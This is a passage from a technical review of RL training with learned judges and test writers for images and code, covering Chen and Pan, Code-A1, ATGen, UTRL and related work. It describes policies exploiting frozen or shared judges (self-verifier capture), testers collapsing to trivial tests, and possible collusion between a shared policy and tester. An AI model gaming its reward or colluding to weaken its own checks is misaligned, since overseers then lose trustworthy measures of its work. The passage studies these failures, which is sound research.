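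The experiment had a two-by-two design. The judge was either frozen at its original weights or shared with the policy, and the reward was either this prompt-matching score or a control score that measured how well the model could remove noise added to the image. All four conditions trained the same policy adapters, and each had five runs with different random seeds. When the judge was shared, it changed only as a side effect of training the generator, since the update did not directly optimize the judge's scores.

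Chen and Pan measured quality independently with a panel of three outside models that predict human preferences (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward) and two benchmarks of how well images match their prompts (GenEval and DPG-Bench). They define *self-verifier capture* as a rise in the model's own score while the panel's score falls. The table gives the change in GenEval score and the final diversity of images generated for the same prompt, with diversity before training set to 1.

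| Reward | Judge | GenEval change, points | Image diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt matching | frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Prompt matching | shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Noise removal | frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Noise removal | shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

The model's GenEval score before training was 49.5, so both prompt-matching losses are large. Freezing the judge avoided only about a fifth of the GenEval loss. On DPG-Bench, the model lost 3.0 points with the frozen judge and 3.9 with the shared one. Just any self-generated reward probably would not have done the same damage, since the noise-removal score used as a control reduced diversity but hardly affected GenEval.

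The captured images were still coherent and varied but departed from the prompt in details such as an action or the position of an object. In one example, a white truck became a van. Three human raters compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, they judged the original model more faithful to the prompt in 67.9% of comparisons with the frozen-judge model and 74.1% with the shared-judge model. They had no clear preference about how well the images were rendered.

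Chen and Pan tested whether the shared judge got worse during training, since a lower benchmark score alone does not prove that it did. Before training, they prepared 300 prompts, each with a good and a bad image, and had the judge score these same images throughout. The AUC, here the probability that the judge ranks a good image above a bad one, stayed at 0.812 for the frozen judge because neither the judge nor the images changed. For the shared judge, it fell to a median of 0.630, with all five runs ending between 0.610 and 0.669. Guessing would give 0.5, so training the generator removed more than half of the judge's advantage over chance.

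Another measure was the change in the model's own score minus the change in the panel's score, both in standard deviations. This gap ranged from 1.93 to 2.99 across the frozen-judge runs and from 4.85 to 6.51 across the shared-judge runs. The ranges don't overlap, and a separation in this direction would happen by chance once in 252 times. Rewriting therefore had a real additional effect, but exploiting the fixed judge was enough to make the images worse.

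### How the frozen judge became stale

The frozen judge became a poor guide to the policy's images as the policy moved away from its starting point. On the policy's current images, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Part of this fall could be a statistical effect, because training selects images that the judge scores highly, and a correlation tends to weaken when the scores span a narrower range. But the panel's average score also fell, so training on the judge's scores was also moving the policy in the wrong direction.

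An obvious remedy is to update the judge periodically and freeze it again. Chen and Pan tried this over five rounds of 2,000 steps, with three random seeds. Between rounds, they trained the judge on the policy's current images using its own labels, which gave it no independent evidence about its errors. Each refresh improved agreement with the panel only briefly, and the improvements shrank. The median peak correlation was 0.50 after the first refresh and 0.19 after the fourth.

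### Repairing it with a locked judge and outside scores

Chen and Pan's fix begins by letting the judge change with the policy for 250 steps and then freezing it. In a separate set of runs, they compared this with three other arrangements. One used a moving average of the shared weights, which follows the policy with a delay. The table's second column shows how much larger the gap between the model's own score and the panel's was than with a frozen judge.

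| Judge | Excess gap | Loss of AUC on the fixed images | Change in panel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 3.42 | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| Moving average of shared weights | 1.96 | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Locked after 250 steps | 0.37 | 0.056 | −0.54 |
| Frozen from the start | −0.01 | 0 | −0.58 |

Locking the judge removed 89% of the excess gap, but the panel's score still fell by about three times the amount Chen and Pan would tolerate. The table also gives little support for the warm-up. The locked judge did almost no better on the panel than one frozen from the start, and it had already lost some accuracy on the fixed images. The GenEval results favour the warm-up more, since scores fell 4.6 points with the locked judge and 7.6 with the frozen one, but these figures come from separate sets of runs.

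The second part of the repair adds outside evidence. After the lock, the panel scores one image in 16, and its score replaces the judge's. With the locked judge, this reduced the fall in the panel's score from 0.54 to 0.03. With a shared judge and the same amount of outside scoring, the panel's score still fell by 0.59. GenEval, which was not used in training, rose to 54.4, above the original 49.5.

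Two refinements raised the score further. Scoring each image at several levels of added noise brought it to 58.5, and choosing more carefully which images to send to the panel brought it to 60.2. The system compares the locked judge with the version that is still changing and sends the panel the images that the changing version overrates most. It then uses the panel's scores to correct the rewards of other images too. On a second image generator, Show-o2, the locked judge alone reduced GenEval from 73.0 to 69.4, and the full repair raised it to 79.2.

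More outside scoring did not always help. When the panel scored every image and the judge's own score was not used, GenEval reached only 51.5, while the panel's score rose far more than in the repaired runs. The policy seems to have begun exploiting the panel, which was itself a fixed judge. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point did not replace outside scores either. Chen and Pan tried seven penalty strengths, including zero, with five runs each. No run both learned as much as the repaired system and kept the panel's score from falling too far.

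### Cooper: updating a judge with outside labels

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in mathematics. Its judge is a 1.5B reward model that reads a question, a reference answer and a solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. *Cooper* compares small language models trained with a fixed copy of this judge, with a copy updated at every step, and with a rule-based program that extracts the final answer and checks it against the reference. The table gives their average accuracy on five benchmarks.

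| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |

The published average is 38.9%, but the five scores listed for that model average 29.2%, so the collapse may have been worse. In the Qwen run with the fixed judge, accuracy on one benchmark began to collapse around step 120, while the reward rose to nearly 1. With the updated judge, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

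This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating, because the updated judge also received new information. For each question, the system picked a solution that the rule-based program accepted, had a language model turn it into a wrong one, and trained the judge to prefer the original. In a separate check, 96% of the solutions the program accepted were correct, although it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions. In Chen and Pan's refreshes, by contrast, the judge learned from its own labels and the benefit soon faded. The two studies suggest that updating a judge helps when the labels come from a more reliable source, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

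The rule-based program was also fixed for the whole run, yet training with it did not collapse and came within about half a point of training with the updated judge. Whether a fixed reward fails therefore depends on how often it accepts wrong answers and how easily the policy can find those answers.

### From learned judges to executed tests

In this respect, a frozen suite of sound tests is closer to Hong and colleagues' rule-based program than to a learned judge. A learned judge can score a wrong output above a right one, and training will then push the policy away from right outputs. Sound tests give every correct program the full reward, so a faulty program can at best tie with a correct one. A frozen tester's blind spots should therefore tend to slow the policy's progress and inflate its reward, as in the calculation above, and are less likely to make its programs worse. The programs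 could still get worse if the policy passed more reliably by leaving out a difficult case that the tests never cover.

This protection depends on sound tests, and unchecked tests are often unsound. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had a model write extra tests for repository tasks whose existing tests accepted wrong solutions. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the correct solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. In another run, a model that judged the new tests by reading them reported that they had fixed 7 of 8 tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one fix.

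Unsound tests can also stall training. *ATGen* compared 3B coders trained on rewards from different fixed testers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the tester, the total reward soon levelled off at about 0.7. The total was the average of three rewards, and the two for formatting had already reached 1, so the coder was passing only about 10% of the tests. The paper attributes this to tests that were not effective enough to learn from. Wrong expected outputs are a likely reason, since only 26.6% of this tester's tests had the right output in a separate evaluation. The coder trained with the paper's own tester, whose expected outputs were right 74.4% of the time, ended up clearly better.

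Running a reference solution removes many of these errors, but not all. SWE-Gym accepts a task only if the reference fix passes its tests. Even so, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejected some other reasonable fix, for example because it required the exact wording of a message that the bug report never mentioned. Two language models made these judgments, and the researchers confirmed each error by running an alternative fix. Policies trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than policies trained on the same number of original tasks. Stored tests make such an audit practical, because the designer checks the same tests that later set the reward.

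If there is no reference solution, a system may run a model's own program to get the expected output, which can be wrong if the model misunderstands the task. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a 4B model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote tasks, each with a program to compute the answer, and trained on whichever of its own solutions agreed with the program. In an early round, all 431 answers that the researchers could check contained the misreading. After three rounds, the model gave the correct reading on at most 3% of samples in the four runs. When a frozen copy from before the model learned the misreading wrote the programs instead, the figure was 23% to 58%. An earlier copy can thus protect against errors that the model picks up after the copy is made, but not against errors it already had.

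The blind spots in that experiment were also hard to remove by prompting. The model with the misreading almost never wrote lists without the number n, and its training examples for this misreading contained none either. When the researchers asked for such lists, it produced none in 2,061 tasks they could check, while the original model produced them in 27% of its tasks.

For code, the equivalent of Chen and Pan's outside scores would be the results of running some of the policy's programs on trusted tests that the frozen tester did not write. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tried something similar with a learned judge that selects programs. It compared a frozen judge with one retrained on the results of running the selected programs. On 40 basic Python problems, retraining did not help, but the frozen judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of them. On a harder set of human-written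 code, the frozen judge's selections scored 0 and the retrained judge's scored 0.153.

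## Training a separate test writer to find faults

Unlike a frozen tester, a separately trained tester can adapt when the policy starts to make different mistakes, because its reward depends on how often current programs fail its tests. Easier tests lower that reward, so the tester has no incentive to help the policy. The most direct comparison with a shared tester comes from *Code-A1*, in which Wang and colleagues trained pairs of Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

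### Opposed rewards in *Code-A1*

For each task, the policy writes eight programs. The tester reads the task and one of these programs, which its prompt always labels "Buggy Code", and writes a suite of five tests meant to make the program fail. It writes eight suites for each program, or 64 per task.

The sandbox uses the reference solution to correct wrong expected outputs, and discards any test that duplicates another or whose input causes an error. A corrected test lowers the tester's soundness score but still counts toward the program's measured failure rate.

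A store called the Mistake Book keeps the tests that programs have failed on each task. Every failure adds 1 to a test's count, every pass subtracts 1, and the system deletes the test when its count reaches 0. Once a task has stored failures, the rewards also depend on H, the share of stored tests that a program passes. With P and V again the shares of new tests that it passes and that are sound as written, they are

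policy: (H + P)/2

tester: α·V + (1 − α)·(H − P + 1)/2

Wang and colleagues set α, the weight on soundness, to 0.5. Suppose a program passes 80% of the stored tests and the tester writes one of two suites for it. The table gives the tester's reward at three values of α.

| Suite | V | P | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: five right answers, program passes all five | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
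| Hard: four right answers, program passes two | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

At 0.5, the hard suite earns slightly more despite its wrong answer. At 1, the easy suite earns more.

H, which Wang and colleagues present as a measure of whether the new tests are harder than the old ones, is the same for all eight suites written for one program. If GRPO compares those eight suites with each other, as their method implies, H cancels out. The store then affects the tester only by halving the weight on difficulty. While the store is empty, one more wrong answer in a suite lowers the reward by as much as one more failed test raises it. Once the store has tests in it, the tester needs two more failed tests to make up for a wrong answer.

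Training lasted 111 steps, about three passes over 9,688 tasks. Beforehand, the researchers fine-tuned the tester on examples that paired a faulty program with the dataset's own tests for the same task. This taught it the required format.

One of the paper's examples shows what the tester learned. The task is to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The policy's program sorts the list and moves two pointers towards each other, but it doesn't skip repeated numbers after a match, so it can return the same triplet twice. The program passed the dataset's eight tests and the eight that the tester wrote before training. After training, the tester wrote inputs such as `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` with a target of 0, for which the program returns −2, 1, 1 twice. Six of the tester's eight new tests expose the fault. The new suite is narrower than the old one, which included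 an empty list and a list with no solution.

### Soundness, difficulty and stored failures

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn, using the 1.5B models. They measured the policy's average accuracy on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, and evaluated the tester on part of UnLeakedTestBench, a collection of real-world functions. The tester's mutation score is the share of deliberately altered programs that its valid tests reject. Its combined score multiplies this by the share of its tests that are correct.

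| Version | Policy accuracy | Tests that are right | Mutation score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 56.95% | 27.05% | 26.41% | 7.14 |
| No stored failures | 55.78% | 25.50% | 27.41% | 6.99 |
| Tester does not see the program | 55.00% | 23.77% | 23.52% | 5.59 |
| Tester writes inputs only | 56.59% | 11.18% | 21.72% | 2.43 |

Removing the store lowered the policy's score by 1.17 points and hardly changed the tester, which fits the calculation that H cancels out of the tester's update. For the policy, H differs from one program to the next, so the stored tests penalize programs that bring back an old fault.

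Wang and colleagues also varied α. At α = 1, the tester wrote trivial tests, which raised the policy's reward but gave it little to learn from. At α = 0, training became unstable. The tester was not penalized for wrong answers, because the reference solution corrected them, so its reward did not depend on working answers out. The tester's outputs became much more random, and they conclude that it found difficult tests by chance instead of learning what makes a test difficult. Its combined score ended at 3.94, compared with 3.63 for the untrained model and 4.35 after fine-tuning alone.

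The shared tester in TCS had the same two problems. Xu and colleagues note that rewarding only soundness can encourage trivial tests. When they instead rewarded only tests that exposed a fault, their 1.5B model received almost no reward for long periods. They solved this by rewarding soundness until about 75% of the tests were right, then switching to rewarding the tester for exposing faults. Shared and separate testers both need this balance, so separating the tester from the policy does not by itself prevent trivial tests.

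### The comparison with one shared model

For their shared baseline, Wang and colleagues trained a single model to write both programs and tests. The next table gives the policy's average accuracy on the three benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model size | Before training | Trained on the dataset's tests | Shared tester | Separate tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
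| 3B | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7B | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

The separate tester led the shared one by 1.07, 1.48 and 0.33 points. Averaging over 32 attempts makes each trained model's score fairly precise, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the 0.33-point lead at 7B could easily be due to chance.

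They attribute the lead to white-box testing, which they consider safe only with two models, so their shared model never saw the programs when it wrote tests. The baseline therefore differs from the full system in two ways, and the ablation without sight of the program helps to tell them apart. These are the 1.5B results:

| | Tester sees only the task | Tester also sees the program |
|---|---|---|
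| Shared tester | 55.88% | not run |
| Separate tester | 55.00% | 56.95% |

Letting the separate tester see the program added 1.95 points. When neither tester saw it, the separate one scored 0.88 points lower than the shared one. On these figures, the whole gain came from seeing the code, not from separating the models. The missing run, in which a shared model sees the programs, could have revealed collusion. Two models would have been unnecessary if the shared model had reached 57%, whereas if its tests had become trivial, that would have been direct evidence for the warning about collusion.

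The 0.88-point deficit doesn't prove that separation is harmful either, because the two versions probably graded programs differently. In the shared version, all eight programs for a task ran on the same 40 tests, while in *Code-A1* each program runs on its own 40. Separate tests are useful when they target each program's weaknesses. But if the tester cannot see the program, some programs get harder tests than others, and GRPO rewards the ones that happened to get easy tests. The ablation would have had this noise if it kept the full system's separate tests for each program.

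The testers' results give little support to the idea that a separate model finds more faults. The table shows the share of correct tests, followed by the mutation score, with five tests per function.

| Model size | Before training | Shared tester | Separate tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 16.29% / 22.30% | 23.39% / 28.91% | 27.05% / 26.41% |
| 3B | 20.93% / 42.55% | 29.64% / 50.92% | 30.86% / 49.56% |
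| 7B | 28.73% / 51.25% | 35.13% / 55.57% | 37.15% / 53.14% |

At every size, the separate tester wrote more tests with the right answer, but the shared tester's valid tests rejected more of the altered programs. The combined scores differ by only 0.2 to 0.4. The shared testers also rejected more altered programs after training than before, so the baseline shows no sign of test weakening. In CURE, a shared tester with its own reward also improved.

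Training a separate tester also took more compute. There were two models to train, and because the tester wrote separate tests for each program, it produced 64 suites per task instead of eight. Wang and colleagues did not give the shared model the same amount of compute.

*Code-A1* also compares its models with those from CURE, and its 3B policy beats CURE's 7B model by 66.15% to 64.33%. The paper acknowledges that CURE's 7B and 14B models started from general-purpose versions of Qwen, while its own started from versions specialized for code. The untrained 7B code model already scored 68.35%, more than CURE's trained 14B model at 68.05%, so this comparison doesn't show whether training a separate test writer helps.

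### Where the "golden" tests came from

Wang and colleagues' tasks come from KodCode, a dataset whose tests a model wrote, though they call these tests "golden" and describe them as human-annotated. In *KodCode*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write both a solution and tests for each question. They kept the pair if the solution passed all the tests and the tests exercised every branch of the solution. Otherwise GPT-4o wrote both again, up to ten times. The project's page describes KodCode as "fully-synthetic".

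*Code-A1* used only questions that KodCode labels as hard, those for which fewer than a third of GPT-4o's attempts produced a solution that passed its own tests. Repeated attempts keep difficult questions in the dataset, but they also give a wrong solution more chances to agree with a wrong test. The KodCode paper checked its method on questions that already had trusted tests. On MBPP, 78 of the 80 solutions it kept were right, after a manual review of ambiguous cases. On LiveCodeBench, 189 of 190 were right. The solutions are therefore mostly reliable, but this check doesn't show how many faulty programs the tests would let through. In the triplet example, all eight tests missed a fault.

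The baseline policy trained on KodCode's tests is therefore a Qwen model with a frozen tester from another family, and *Code-A1* did not compare model-written tests with human ones. GPT-4o also influenced the other versions. *Code-A1* used GPT-4o's solutions as the reference for checking and repairing tests, and its tests as examples for fine-tuning the separate tester. Wang and colleagues describe this fine-tuning only for the separate tester, so the shared model may have started without it.

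### Stored tests compared with live training

Wang and colleagues also had different testers write fixed test suites and trained a new 1.5B policy on each. This separates the effect of a tester's quality from the benefit of updating the tester alongside the policy.

| Source of the tests | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained tester, stored | 69.68% | 63.66% | 32.85% | 55.40% |
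| Fine-tuned tester, stored | 71.49% | 64.24% | 32.93% | 56.22% |
| GPT-4o (KodCode), stored | 71.15% | 63.30% | 34.23% | 56.23% |
| Tester from *Code-A1*, stored | 71.67% | 64.42% | 34.17% | 56.75% |
| Tester from *Code-A1*, trained live | 72.69% | 63.33% | 34.82% | 56.95% |

Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's tests brought the tester level with GPT-4o, and training it against the policy added another half point. Live training scored only 0.20 points higher than using stored suites from the trained tester, and it did worse on MBPP+. The stored suites gave 1.35 of the 1.55 points that live training gained over the untrained tester's suites.

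The results with stored suites are another reason to doubt the ablation in which the separate tester could not see the program. That version averaged 55.00%, less than a policy trained on stored tests from the untrained tester. A trained tester that keeps writing new tests should not do worse than that policy's tests unless something else in the live set-up was harmful. A plausible cause is that the programs in a group were graded on different tests, whereas a stored suite is the same for every program.

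In another experiment, the researchers used the 3B tester's tests to choose the best of 16 programs. The tester wrote these tests from the task description alone. When the trained policy wrote the programs, the choice was right 67.81% of the time, compared with 67.45% when the untrained model wrote the tests. For the untrained policy's programs, the figures were 65.82% and 65.13%. Training thus improved the tester slightly even when it could not see the programs.

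### *ATGen*: training a tester on harder faults

*Code-A1* trains the policy and tester together, so it is hard to tell how much the tester learns from facing new faults. *ATGen*, which Qingyao Li and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, trains only the tester. They took 3,000 problems from APPS and Codeforces, two collections of programming problems, and had GPT-4o-mini write faulty programs for them. They used 16,822 pairs for training and 911 for evaluation, each consisting of a problem and a faulty program.

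The tester sees the problem and the faulty program, and writes one test. Its reward has three equally weighted parts: following the format, giving an expected output that matches the reference solution's, and making the faulty program fail. The tester can get the last part only if the expected output is right. In *Code-A1*, by contrast, a tester that gives a wrong expected output can still get a reward for difficulty after the sandbox repairs the test.

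To keep the faults challenging, the system has GPT-4o-mini write several new programs for the same problem and looks for one that passes the tester's current test but fails the human-written tests. If it finds one, that program replaces the original. The "adaptive" version searches only when the tester has already exposed the original program's fault, while the "unconditional" version searches every time.

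*ATGen* calls this an adversarial loop, but GPT-4o-mini never changes. The system selects harder faults from a fixed source, and the supply is limited. It found a suitable program for 17.1% of the training pairs with up to ten attempts, 23.0% with up to 20, and 23.7% with up to 30.

The table compares 7B testers on the 911 evaluation pairs, with GPT-4-turbo for reference. The hardest third contains the programs whose faults an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had exposed least often.

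| Tester | Right output | Right output and program fails | Same, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 26.56% | 14.37% | 7.56% |
| UTGen, fine-tuned on fixed examples | 31.83% | 16.24% | 8.55% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.16% | 23.38% | 20.06% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed faults | 71.56% | 34.02% | 18.42% |
| Reinforcement learning, adaptive faults | 74.42% | 36.99% | 21.05% |

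Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of faults, which raised the share of exposed programs by almost 20 points. The harder faults added 3 more. An appendix reports 36.22% for the adaptive version instead of 36.99%, so differences of about a point may be noise. At 7B, the unconditional version scored 34.57%, barely better than training on fixed faults, but at 3B it did best, with 32.38% against 29.96%. On the hardest third, the adaptive tester exposed about eight more programs than the one trained on fixed faults, and GPT-4-turbo came within a point of the adaptive tester without special training.

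The kind of fault used in training also mattered. In one variant, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to plant a subtle bug that would pass the tester's current test, which is much more efficient than waiting for a suitable program to turn up. After training on these bugs, the adaptive tester exposed faults in only 32.71% of the evaluation programs, fewer than after training on the original fixed faults. Li and colleagues infer that planted bugs differ from the mistakes a model makes when trying to solve a problem. This favours training the tester on the policy's own failed programs, as *Code-A1* does.

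*ATGen*'s frozen 7B tester was a better source of reward for a 3B policy than either UTGen or the untrained Qwen tester, on both APPS and Codeforces. With UTGen's tests, the share of tests that the policy passed stayed low after step 50 and did not clearly improve. The share was much higher with *ATGen*'s tests.

This experiment shows that a better tester can train a better policy, but it doesn't show that searching for harder faults helped, because it trained no policy with the tester that had learned from fixed faults. The policy may have benefited mainly from tests that were more often correct, since UTGen and the untrained tester each gave the right output less than a third of the time.

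### How a reference solution confounds the comparison

Both *Code-A1* and *ATGen* use a reference solution to decide which tests are correct. This makes training practical but changes what makes a good tester. *ATGen* measures the difference directly. The researchers trained one tester with separate rewards for a correct output and for an input that makes the faulty program fail, so a revealing input earned a reward even if the output was wrong. They trained another only on tests that were both correct and revealing.

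| Reward | Right output | Program fails, output as written and right | Program fails, output from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and input rewarded separately | 44.67% | 30.07% | 62.56% |
| Only right and revealing tests rewarded | 67.72% | 29.74% | 47.53% |

The two testers are equally good at exposing faults when they have to supply the outputs themselves, but when a reference solution supplies them, the tester that gets far more outputs wrong on its own is clearly better. A ranking of testers from a system that corrects their outputs may therefore not hold in one that doesn't.

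The ablations in *Code-A1* support the same conclusion. When the tester wrote only inputs and the reference solution supplied every output, the policy's score fell by only 0.36 points, although the tester became much worse at writing complete tests. The tester contributed to the policy's training mainly by supplying inputs. Wang and colleagues did not include a control that ran the reference solution on inputs from a simple random generator, which would have helped show how much a trained tester adds.

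Repair also hides the errors that a shared tester is most likely to cause. If the policy and tester both treat 0 as the largest number in `[-5, -2]`, repair turns the harmful test into one that exposes the fault. The policy gets the same reward as if the tester had not made the same mistake.

A reference solution would also prevent a shared tester from helping the policy by making a wrong output count as right, but the tester could still choose easy inputs. A comparison with reference checking therefore measures only part of the effect that sharing could have. The small gap between shared and separate testers in *Code-A1* might be larger without a reference solution, or separation might make no difference there either. The published runs don't show which is true.

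They also don't show that a separate tester can work without the reference. On UnLeakedTestBench, the trained testers in *Code-A1* gave the right answer 27% to 37% of the time. If their tests on the training tasks were about as accurate, most would have been unsound before repair. Opposed rewards would make this worse, because the difficulty reward favours tests that programs fail, and a wrong expected output makes correct programs fail.

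Rewarding failures also encourages tests that depend on arbitrary details of the reference solution. For example, the tests in the triplet task require the triplets in a particular order, although the description does not specify one. A tester with opposed rewards can get more reward by choosing inputs with several triplets, because a correct program may return them in a different order and fail.

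*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that guards against this. It trains two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, one to write tests for bug reports in code repositories and one to repair the code. A test earns nothing unless it fails on the original code and passes with the reference repair. If it meets both conditions, its reward depends on how it classifies up to eight other repairs whose correctness is known. Its score is the average of two shares, the correct repairs that pass and the wrong ones that fail. The reward is 0.2 if this score is below 0.8, 0.5 if it is at least 0.8 but below 1, and 1 if the test classifies every repair correctly. A test that requires some detail of the reference repair therefore loses reward when it rejects another correct repair.

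*ExecCritic* also shows how a separate tester performs in use, when it no longer has the reference solution. The system accepts any test that fails on the original code, and the repairing model revises its work until it passes the test or runs out of attempts. The tester never sees the repair, and the repairing model cannot change the test. Tests from the untrained tester still lowered the untrained repairing model's fix rate from 61.2% to 57.3%. Only 22.2% of these tests both failed on the original code and passed with the reference repair. Tao and colleagues point out that separate contexts do not make errors independent, since both models can misread the bug report in the same way.

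Training raised the share of such tests to 62.2%. With both models trained, the system fixed 72.6% of bugs, compared with 68.3% for the trained repair model without tests. The tester used a reference solution during training but did not need one afterward. The full system used more computation.

Shared testers rely on trusted answers too. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests, and scores its programs on the dataset's tests. *ACE* (2026) relies on trusted answers less than most methods because its adversarial tests need no verified outputs, but it still uses trusted tests to choose which programs to train on. In their survey, Liang and colleagues point out such hidden dependencies and recommend freezing a trained tester and evaluating it on new tasks, on faults from an independent source and on programs by other model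 families. They also call for controls with the same budget, to show whether the interaction between two models helps or whether the tester just benefits from seeing more faulty programs.

To isolate the effect of training the tester separately, an experiment would have to train shared and separate testers both with and without reference checking, giving them the same access to the programs and the same number of tests. It would have to measure the results with trusted tests that don't influence any reward. Wang and colleagues list the need for reference solutions as a limitation and suggest using agreement among several programs instead, but this would not filter out mistakes that most of the programs share.

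## How a fixed test writer falls behind an improving policy

A frozen tester keeps writing the same kinds of tests while training changes the programs it has to judge. *Staleness* is the resulting loss of accuracy on the policy's current programs. The tests may become so easy that they no longer distinguish between those programs, and a growing share of the remaining faulty programs may be ones the tester misses.

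### When every program gets the same score

If the tests are too easy for the policy, whole groups of programs pass and the policy learns nothing from them. If each of eight programs independently passes the whole suite with probability R, the chance that all eight get the same all-or-nothing reward is R^8 + (1 − R)^8. This is about 2% when R is 0.60, 25% when R is 0.84 and 66% when R is 0.95. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes groups with identical rewards more common at the same average pass rate.

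When all eight programs in a group receive the same reward but some are faulty, the policy misses a useful signal that better tests would have produced. If all eight are correct, nothing is lost, because the policy has no more to learn from that task.

Groups can also be uniform because everything fails. Before training *ZeroCoder*, Fan and colleagues ran each untrained model's programs on its own tests for each of 5,000 problems and recorded the results in a matrix. They measured how varied the results were by the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, which is 1 if everything passes and 0 if everything fails. About half the problems had rank 0, so uniform failure was more common at the start than uniform success. Fan and colleagues kept only the problems with a rank of at least 2, which left between 990 and 1,396, depending on the model. They filtered only once, so problems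 that became too easy later were not removed.

### When faulty programs pass

Training also changes which faults remain. It reinforces faulty programs that pass the tests and suppresses those that fail, so the tester's miss rate can rise even though the tester has not changed.

Let p be the share of the policy's programs that are correct and m the miss rate. If all the tests are sound and a program earns 1 for passing all of them, the average reward is

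R = p + (1 − p)·m

In a hypothetical example, the share of correct programs, p, rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the miss rate, m, rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The reward rises from 0.60 to 0.84, a gain of 0.24, although p grew by only 0.10. If the miss rate had stayed at 0.2, the reward would have reached only 0.68. The other 0.16 comes from faulty programs that the tests no longer catch.

Many combinations of p and m give the same reward, so the reward curve alone cannot show which one has occurred:

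| Case | Correct programs, p | Miss rate, m | Reward | Faulty share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Miss rate stays the same | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 5% |
| All passing programs become likelier by the same factor | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 17% |
| The example above | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 29% |
| No gain in correctness | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 40% |

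In the third row, training does not favour faulty programs over correct ones, yet the miss rate more than doubles because training has removed many of the faulty programs that the tests catch. The fourth row is worse because the share of programs with a missed fault grew from 0.10 to 0.24, while correct programs became only 1.2 times as common. Programs with missed faults must therefore have some advantage beyond passing the tests.

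A designer can tell these cases apart by running trusted tests on a sample of the passing programs. The designer can skip the failing ones, because a program that fails a sound test is faulty. If a share f of the passing programs is faulty, then p = R·(1 − f) and m = R·f/(1 − p).

A tester's score depends on the programs it faces, so *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compares testers on the same stored set of candidate repairs. A tester trained with reinforcement learning rejected 87.4% of the wrong repairs, compared with 73.0% for one trained by imitating examples. To measure staleness, a researcher would instead run one unchanged tester on programs from successive stages of the policy's training.

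The same paper has indirect evidence on staleness. With the original repair model, replacing the original tester with the trained one raised the share of problems solved from 31.9% to 36.5%. If the original tester had become badly stale as the repair model improved, replacing it should have helped more with the improved repair model. The estimated difference between the two gains was −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 2.4), so staleness had no large effect in that experiment, though it could have had a small one.

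### UTRL: alternating between tester and policy

UTRL, which Lee and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, provides the closest thing to a direct measurement for code. It trains a tester and a policy in turn, so each is frozen while the other learns. Both start as copies of Qwen3-4B but have separate weights. They train on 15,249 programming-contest tasks, each with a reference solution.

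In the tester's phase, the policy writes eight programs for a task and the tester writes a suite of N tests from the description alone. The reference solution determines which tests are sound. The tester's reward combines two parts:

discrimination = (programs that fail at least one sound test) / 8

validity = (sound tests) / max(N, 12)

reward = 0.85 · discrimination + 0.15 · validity

In the policy's phase, a program's reward is the share of the suite's sound tests that it passes.

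The minimum denominator of 12 in the validity formula stops the tester from earning a high score with a very short suite. Suppose one suite has three tests, all sound, another has twelve tests, eight of them sound, and both catch three of the eight programs. If validity were just the share of sound tests, the short suite would score 0.47 and the long one 0.42. With the minimum, the short suite scores 0.36 and the long one still scores 0.42.

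When Lee and colleagues removed this minimum, the tester collapsed to writing two or three trivial tests, copied from the basic examples in the task description. Giving the tester its own weights and a reward for finding faults did not prevent this. The collapse probably happened because several tests in a suite often catch the same programs, so dropping a difficult test barely weakens the suite's ability to tell good programs from bad ones and removes the risk of a wrong answer.

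Lee and colleagues also varied the weight on discrimination, training a tester for 50 steps at each setting. They then used each tester's suites to choose the best of 32 programs per task, and checked the choices with about 200 human-written tests per task.

| Weight on discrimination | Sound tests | Correct choices, programs by Qwen3-4B | Correct choices, programs by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
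| 0 | 64.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.85 | 57.2% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
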